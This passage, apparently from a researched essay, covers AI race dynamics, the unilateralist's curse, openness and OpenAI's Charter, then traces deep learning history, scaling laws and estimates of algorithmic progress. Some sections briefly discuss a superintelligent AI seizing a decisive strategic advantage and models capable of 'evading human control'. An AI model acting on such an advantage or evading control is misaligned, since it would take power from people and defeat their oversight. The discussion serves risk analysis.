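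With n equally ignorant teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. If µ = e, five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.2, and four races in five would end in disaster. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own low standards, while the benefit of overtaking a rival stays the same.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. If all of them know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, again with e = 1. The leader will choose a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the rival would gain by competing. At 0.3, the leader's score is 0.5, which the rival could match only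 by taking no precautions and so making disaster certain.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster at e = 1:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

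In this model, more teams usually mean more danger. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. If everyone's capability is public instead, five teams carry more than twice the risk of two, because the top two of five are usually closer in capability than a pair would be. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, however, that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

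The model assumes that every team's capability is drawn from the same range, so a garage project has the same chance of winning as a company with a thousand times its budget. If that is unrealistic, the number of teams is a misleading measure of risk. With full information, only the gap between the best two teams affects the leader's safety, so adding ten teams with no chance of winning makes no difference. The model therefore supports having fewer close rivals, but it gives no reason to worry about small groups unless they could win.

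The teams in the model also all want the same things and differ only in skill and luck. None is especially careful, so the result supports having few developers, but it gives no reason to prefer those that describe themselves as careful. Precautions in the model always slow a team down. If safety work also made AI more useful, teams would have less reason to skimp on it.

Policy can reduce the enmity between teams as well as their number. In the model's formula for ignorant teams, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. If the two teams above had e = 0.5, both would choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging projects.

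Real developers have shown both hostility and cooperation. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models. The same week, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

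### When everyone means well

Groups that want only the common good can still be dangerous if there are many of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a harmful step that any one of several groups can take alone, when each has only its own imperfect estimate of whether the step is safe. If each of N groups independently misjudges the step as safe with probability p, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 5 per cent, that is 23 per cent for 5 groups and 92 per cent for 50.

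The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions. As Armstrong (2016) observed in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the price was too high. Similarly, the most optimistic group decides whether the harmful step happens, whatever the average opinion. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. One landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was more harmful.

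The formula holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so they will often be wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance of the harmful step would stay at 5 per cent however many there were. Suppose that half of each group's 5 per cent comes from a mistake they all share and half from its own mistakes. The chance that somebody takes the step is then about 14 per cent for 5 groups and 73 per cent for 50. Shared mistakes therefore weaken the argument for having few developers. They also make other groups less useful as a check, because nobody objects to a mistake that every group makes.

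Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which a group in this position becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The groups can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, or each group can ask what the step would be worth if every other group's estimate were lower than its own. In the paper's example, the step's true value and the error in each group's estimate both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If only one group could act, it should do so on any estimate above 0. The threshold for each group rises to 0.54 if two groups could act, and to 1 if four could.

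Groups can also keep their own opinion and still defer to a law, a vote or a chosen decision-maker. The paper's deliberately silly example is a rule that the tallest person decides. This rule removes the curse, because only one person's mistake can cause the step, but it doesn't protect against that person's biases. With p = 5 per cent, a single decider takes the harmful step 5 per cent of the time, while a majority of five independent groups does so about 0.1 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore a good argument for deciding together, but a much weaker one for leaving the decision to a single developer.

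A vote works only if the groups know about each other and accept the result. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas noted that the groups may not know that the others exist, and recommended institutions that make such situations rarer. American microbiologists did coordinate in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California the following February. But those scientists could identify one another. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because the most optimistic country can still go ahead.

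Deciding who should vote is also hard. People who think a technology is too dangerous often don't acquire the means to build it, so a vote among those who could build it leaves out many of the sceptics. And if an agreement needs everyone's consent, the unilateralist's curse is reversed, and the most pessimistic party can block something useful.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also raises an important objection to its own proposal. Much progress has come from dissidents who did what most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them probably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes better than the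 failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some extra boldness useful in the past. The historical record is a reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about a step that nobody could reverse, since the world survived the mistakes of earlier mavericks and could learn from them.

### What a lead is for

The race model assumes that the first AI is extremely powerful. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked when being first would give a project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. The answer depends on the speed of progress and the leader's head start, both of which Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about. Bostrom expected a single leader if the rise to superintelligence took days, and several projects side by side if it took decades. If it took months or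 a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

Those who have such an advantage may not use it. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and didn't use it to take over the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might be more likely to use its advantage, because it might be less uncertain of success and wouldn't have to keep a human organisation together.

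He thought the winning project could be large or small. Copying a human brain in software would take a large engineering programme. But if AI needed only one more insight beyond published work, a small team or even one person might supply it, and governments would find a project that small harder to detect.

A lead can also give a developer time to be careful. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer a year ahead could do that work and still be first, but one only a month ahead would lose its lead to any rival that skipped it. Safety measures might also make an AI a hundred times slower, which only a developer with a large lead could accept.

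### Publishing

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing algorithms, scientific ideas and source code as early as possible. This would leave developers closer in capability, because they would then differ mostly in computing power and data. If enough developers were nearly equal, he expected at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

But openness also spreads control, because publishing a breakthrough removes the large lead that one lucky laboratory could gain by keeping it secret. Bostrom thought that a small group was more likely to gain a huge advantage from a secret breakthrough than from owning most of the world's computers. Computing power is distributed more widely than a secret algorithm would be, roughly in line with wealth, and governments can control it to some extent.

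A small group could build AI first. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability 1 − exp(−ry), and a team of n has found it with probability 1 − exp(−rny). The probability of having found all k ideas is the corresponding probability raised to the power k.

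Suppose r is 0.01 and the work lasts ten years. A lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding a given idea, and a team of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If AI needs five ideas and nobody publishes, the team has about a 10 per cent chance of finding them all, and the lone researcher has about a one in 128,000 chance. If four of the five ideas are already public, the team's chance rises to 63 per cent and the lone researcher's to 9.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of ten people working separately succeeds is then also 63 per cent. So if computers are already powerful enough and only one idea is missing, openness makes it more likely that a small group starts the intelligence explosion and controls what follows.

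Bostrom doubted that many AIs of similar strength would hold each other in check, as some people hoped they would. AIs based on the same published design might all have the same flaw, and a balance among AIs need not favour people. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

He distinguished control by a few people from worldwide coordination. A world with a single highest decision-making body, which he called a singleton, could still reflect many people's wishes. It might be better at preventing the release of a weapon that nobody can defend against. Someone could therefore oppose giving one company control of AI and still want strong global institutions.

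Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about algorithms and code would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe if it narrowed the leading project's advantage in the final stage. He favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race. A project could publish freely at first and stop later, so its early openness would not guarantee that it would share advanced AI. Outsiders would also have to judge whether the project deserved its lead. Bostrom remarked that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

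### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI faced this conflict almost from the start. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would publish its findings royalty-free, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. One of them, Elon Musk, said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have all the power. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people feared letting a few people choose the values of advanced AI.

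In April 2018 OpenAI was still publishing most of its research. In testimony to Congress that month, Clark (2018) listed tools for other researchers and new algorithms with their code among OpenAI's main contributions. But in its Charter, issued the same month, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

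In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The company defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but the promise would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

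In the race model, OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help the leading project removes a competitor when competition is most dangerous. If there are only two teams, it ends the race. It might also help earlier, because a team that expects its rival's support has less to fear from being careful. But it concentrates development in one project, although OpenAI had promised in the same document to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The promise doesn't apply if the leader is careless, and OpenAI decides whether a rival's values are good enough. By the time it has to decide, the company may have investors and staff who would lose a great deal if it stopped.

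In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the ways it kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. Mint reported that in October 2025 the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to become a more traditional for-profit business, in which the original nonprofit, now a foundation, owns about a quarter of the stock.

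In June 2026, OpenAI's Charter still included the promise to stop competing, but Altman's more recent *Our principles* (2026) didn't repeat it. Altman wrote that power over superintelligence should not belong to a handful of companies, and he expected OpenAI to work with other AGI projects at times to solve serious safety problems before going further. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described competition as a protection against concentrated power. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wanted many successful developers instead of a "sole winner", with shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. This position is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' advice to reduce enmity than to their advice to reduce the number of teams.

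### A group nobody is watching

OpenAI can keep its promise only if it knows that another project exists, how close it is and how careful it is. It can learn a good deal about a large company from products, publications and former employees, but it may know nothing about ten people working in private. Even the group may not have two years' warning if its method looks unpromising until a late breakthrough.

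A careful group that had the key idea but few chips could come forward to seek the help it needed from OpenAI. But to prove that it was close, it would have to reveal much of its method to a competitor, which would then judge whether it qualified for help. Bostrom had suggested that a trusted neutral party might monitor progress at different organisations and help settle disputes. The Charter doesn't provide for one, and a group that wanted to stay hidden would have no reason to contact one anyway.

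The promise does not restrain a careless group, and if many groups could take the dangerous step, one company's withdrawal barely lowers the overall risk. If fifty independent groups each have a 5 per cent chance of misjudgement, the chance that at least one takes the step is 92.3 per cent. With forty-nine groups, it is 91.9 per cent.

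## 2012–2022: Where the deep learning breakthroughs came from

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in New York in 2011, they argued from farming, industry and the evolution of brains, because AI had achieved little by then. That began to change in 2012. In deep learning, a network with many layers of adjustable parameters learns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Four systems show how the method developed from its first big success to today's language models. For each, we can distinguish who had the idea from who had the means to exploit it.

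### Two graphics cards

ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. The organisers supplied more than a million labelled examples and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the kind of network that won that year's contest, later called AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who worked at the University of Toronto, trained a network of 60 million parameters in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games.

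AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images, while every other team's entry got at least 25 per cent wrong, according to *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence about the future of AI. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type that dates from the 1980s. The Toronto team that built it got such a network to work at a much larger size than before, and expected it to improve further with faster chips and more data.

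A few months earlier, a team at Google had trained a much larger network on 16,000 processor cores to find patterns in images from YouTube videos. The two tasks were different, so nobody can compare the results directly, but AlexNet had far more influence on later research. Yudkowsky's view implied this kind of upset, in which a small team's better design beats a large company's computers. In 2013 Google bought the small company that AlexNet's three creators had founded.

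### From attention to the transformer

Two years later, neural networks for translation worked badly on long sentences because they compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that kept a separate list for each source word. Before writing each new word, the network uses a mechanism called attention, which gives every source word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes the lists in those proportions. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, for example, it put most of the weight on "Area" while writing "zone".

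Cho and Bengio were at the University of Montreal, and Bahdanau gave his address as Jacobs University Bremen. A typical training run took about 110 hours on one graphics card, and the longest took 252. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the longest run reached 28.5. Moses, an established translation program without a neural network at its core, scored 33.3, but on sentences without rare words the longest run beat it by 36.2 to 35.6. Bahdanau and colleagues built on a translation network that Cho, Bengio and others had published the same year, and on another from Google. They also credited Alex Graves with a similar method for generating handwriting.

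*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept the attention mechanism of earlier language networks but dropped their word-by-word processing. In those networks, each step had to wait for the one before, so extra processors were of limited use. The transformer compares all the words in a sentence with one another at once. A 50-word sentence takes 2,500 comparisons in each layer, but a chip can do them in parallel, whereas the earlier networks needed 50 successive steps. This made it practical to train much larger networks.

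"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom did the work at Google. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips, a run that a university department could have afforded. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over two points better than any previous system. They estimated that training took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about an eighth of what Google's previous ensemble of models had needed.

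But the final run was only a small part of the work. Vaswani and colleagues credit one member with testing "countless model variants". *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) describes later experiments on English-to-Czech translation, in which the best model trained on eight chips for eight days, or 64 chip-days. All the experiments together took about four years of chip time, more than twenty times as much. A group with just enough computing power for the final run may therefore be unable to do the experiments needed to find the best model.

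### GPT-3

Leading language models still took little computing power to train in 2018. ELMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, trained for two weeks on three gaming graphics cards, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). The smaller version of Google's BERT took four days on 16 of the company's own chips.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3. The paper had 31 authors, most of them at OpenAI, and described the approach as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens using Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, which took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI didn't publish the training time, but if each chip managed 2.5 × 10^13 operations a second, the run needed about 3.5 million chip-hours,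 or two weeks on 10,000 chips.

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly with no examples and 71.2 per cent with some, which matched the best systems trained specifically to answer without reference texts. It did poorly on some tests of reading and logical inference. One participant in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared projects of this size to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills.

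The table shows how long each training run would have taken on the eight chips used to train the transformer, ignoring limits on memory. The compute figures for AlexNet and attention assume the chips used for them ran at a third of their maximum speed.

| System | Authors | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on eight P100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | 5 × 10^17 | 2 hours |
| Attention, 2014 | 3 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 6 hours |
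| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 3.5 days |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 130 years |

### What a larger budget buys

OpenAI had a reason to expect such a large run to succeed. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3, or about 5 per cent.

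The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

C is the compute used to train a model of the best size for that amount of compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The loss follows the same kind of curve for parameters (exponent 0.076) and training data (exponent 0.095), as long as nothing else is in short supply.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which lowers it to 2.67 and raises the typical probability from 5 per cent to 6.9 per cent. Another factor of ten lowers the loss to 2.38 and raises the probability to 9.2 per cent. Halving the original loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The same number happens to appear in Hanson's thought experiment about twenty deep insights. If each insight had doubled the effect of a developer's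 compute, all twenty together would have halved the loss.

These gains were slow but predictable, and a modest fall in loss could bring a large gain in useful abilities. A scaling law makes a large training run easier to finance, though it wouldn't persuade an investor to back Hanson's imaginary UberTool. A company can train a series of cheap models, fit a curve to their results and estimate the loss it would get by spending a hundred times as much.

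The curve also implied that a competitor using the same method with a hundredth of the compute would have a loss about 26 per cent higher. Small changes in design couldn't close that gap. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. They were comparing transformers with one another, though, so their result doesn't rule out a very different design with a much better curve.

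Many later researchers add a constant to the formula for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local description of experiments rather than a theorem, since the slope can differ between ranges. Researchers also disagree about why the law holds. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar curves for small transformers trained to predict random walks through a random network, so the structure of language can't be the only cause.

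In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected the 2020 scaling law's advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. This rule is simple, and a small company could use it for free once DeepMind published it, but discovering it was expensive, because DeepMind trained more than 400 models to do so.

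### Universities and companies

As budgets grew, universities mostly stopped building the largest models. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the biggest models had risen from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. By then industry's models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. The difference in compute was probably larger, because bigger models usually train on more data. Under the 2020 scaling law, 29 times the parameters correspond to about 100 times the compute. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry also rose, from 21 per cent in 2004 to about 70 per cent in 2020.

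*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that teams made up only of academics had become rarer in fields that need a lot of compute, especially large pretrained models. Academics were increasingly studying open models that companies had paid for and published, and testing their own ideas on them.

The largest training runs have kept growing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. xAI's main cluster had about 200,000 chips that year. If each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster could have repeated GPT-3's pretraining in little more than an hour. Developers have built larger clusters since, but they rarely publish how much compute they used to train each model, so figures for the newest models are rough.

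Development thus became fairly concentrated without anyone deciding it should be. This helps regulators, who have only a few companies to find and can look for their data centres. It also weakens one of the checks that Dai found lacking in the Institute's plan, because fewer outsiders can repeat an experiment at full scale. And because these companies are close rivals, none of them has the long lead that Bostrom thought a careful developer would need.

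### How often technology jumps

A decade of steady progress doesn't rule out a sudden jump from some future idea. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the temperature at which materials superconduct, to find out how common such jumps are. The researchers measured each advance in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

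AI Impacts found 88 jumps that put a trend at least ten years ahead, 39 of them by at least a hundred. Many came from sparse or erratic data, where a surprising point means little. The researchers judged that only ten events had clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Of the trends studied, 32 per cent had at least one jump of this kind. AI Impacts had deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so the share for technology in general should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, used a looser standard and found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies.

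Some of the ten jumps came from gradual improvement, much as Fermi's pile did. Aeroplanes flew faster and further each year, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could cross it without stopping. That aeroplane was about four times as fast as the best liners.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend, depending on the error measure, an estimate based on only two earlier years of the contest. Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies, and each measures skill at a single task. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considered several arguments that general AI will be an exception. One is that intelligence might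 depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it would suddenly make an enormous advance. The group replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. It found none of the arguments convincing but called the question open.

The study is even less informative about an intelligence explosion, because a feedback loop could make progress extremely fast without any single step being a jump. It also gives little support to the idea that jumps come from small groups. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and most of the other events needed large budgets too. The closest to a cheap discovery was in superconductors. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found that a ceramic could superconduct at about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The next year, a different team following up their idea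 made the century-sized jump, to over 90 degrees.

### Do small groups invent and large ones win?

The four AI systems are weaker evidence than they seem for the pattern in which a few people have an idea and a rich company turns it into something powerful. AlexNet's inventors had the idea and also built the best system of the year themselves, because two gaming cards were enough then. Ideas cost little to demonstrate while a field is young and nobody has a reason to spend millions on them yet. A small group's chance of winning therefore depends on how much its rivals have already invested in the same approach and how much that investment helps.

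These cases are also famous because they succeeded. Suppose a thousand small groups each have a 0.3 per cent chance of making a major discovery, and ten large laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance. On average, the small groups will make three discoveries and the laboratories one. Small groups would then account for most of the discoveries in a history of the field, even though each laboratory was over thirty times as likely to succeed as each small group. Those individual odds matter to someone who wants to fund the winner, but the risk of a dangerous discovery anywhere depends on the combined chance across all the groups, which could be high even if nobody could say in advance which one to watch.

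The transformer came from a team of only eight people, but they had Google's chips, code and colleagues, so it doesn't count as an outsider's success either. The four cases suggest that small groups outside the large companies could contribute important ideas throughout the decade, but that by 2020 they could no longer build the best language model. This conclusion applies to methods that improve with scale. Some researchers think a different method could work without scale, and past training runs can't show whether they are right.

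The decade's events mostly matched Hanson's predictions about who would lead. Spending became a good guide to which developers were ahead. Competitors could use ideas as soon as they were published, and OpenAI built its language models on the transformer, a design from Google. Yudkowsky had expected competing projects to be unable to use each other's improvements, but nearly all of them adopted the transformer and trained it on similar chips.

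Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to being right about design. Hanson had expected capability to come from many specialised parts, but GPT-3 translated, answered questions and did simple arithmetic with one general network trained only to predict text. A handful of people could have written the program. But Hanson was right that content matters, since the network had absorbed its content from hundreds of billions of words written by other people. Yudkowsky's central claim was about AI that does the work of improving AI, and in 2020 people were still doing nearly all of that work.

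## 2022–2026: Who gains when algorithms improve

By 2020 a small group could no longer afford to train the best language model, but the cost of matching any particular model kept falling. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of cloud computing to train. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of that. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) concluded in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such savings give small developers access to what was once too expensive for them, but that large developers usually stay ahead.

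### One curve, two effects

The model calculates an AI system's performance from the developer's investment in two steps. The first converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of chips. The second converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the developer's methods. As a formula, performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h is the first step and f_a is the second.

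On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, this is a rising curve. Cheaper chips or better methods shift it left, which is the access effect, and up, which is the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of a large, a medium and a small investor, who all want to train a model with "Capability X". Suppose training such a model costs $1 billion at first, the three investors can spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million, and each round of improvements makes training ten times cheaper. The large investor can train the model after one round, the medium one after two and the small one after three. After the third round, the large investor's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

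If a dangerous capability, such as designing bioweapons or evading human control, requires a very capable general model, a large developer should therefore normally reach it first. Others would then have some warning before the capability spread.

The diagram assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions probably understate the leaders' advantage, because large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The third overstates the leaders' advantage, because others can use open weights, such as those Meta published for Llama 2 in July 2023, or steal closed ones.

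Pilz and colleagues also allow for cases in which a developer's size matters less. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognised more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly improve on them and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous models may also be specialised and need little compute to train. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a three-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One H100 chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second could do that much computation in about 70 hours.

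A leader may also have a dangerous capability that its tests miss. If the leaders slow down for safety, their lead can shrink. Even if they all refused to build a model that nobody could control, falling costs would let more and more other people build it.

Pilz and colleagues discuss secret methods as an advantage of large developers, which can hire the most researchers. But a small group could also have a secret method, and if it were efficient enough, it would make up for the group's lack of compute. How likely that is depends on how fast methods improve and whether the improvements work at a small scale.

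### Three estimates of the pace

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They assumed that each parameter and token counts for more every year, as people learn to use them better, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the results. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The margin of error runs from five to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

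Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models of one generation share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

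This result depends heavily on k, because if compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold fall a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher measured how quickly the record for the least training compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and an average with subjective weights was about sixtyfold. Scher's best guess, which also took other evidence into account, was twentyfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

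As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which had come out seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. That works out to an efficiency gain of about fortyfold a year.

Such comparisons are noisy. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that pace would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or more than 240 million, but the gap may only show that OpenAI already used compute more efficiently than xAI. A reader suspected that such inefficient models had inflated Scher's result. Excluding xAI's earlier Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16.

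### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Ho and colleagues (2024) left out post-training, where developers have since made large gains. Epoch AI lists an estimate of a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried to remove distilled models, while Scher kept them. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3 per cent as much training compute, not counting the compute Google had spent on BERT itself.

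Scher had a good reason to keep such models. The post is about catching up, and in practice a follower can learn from the model that got there first. But a group that wants to be first has no such model to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore more relevant to whether a small group could start an intelligence explosion before anyone else, and the higher ones to how fast a dangerous capability would spread.

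Poor measurement explains some of the rest. Newer models may do better on popular benchmarks because developers train for them. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which isn't counted in training compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false and warns that correcting it could change the estimate severalfold.

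Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

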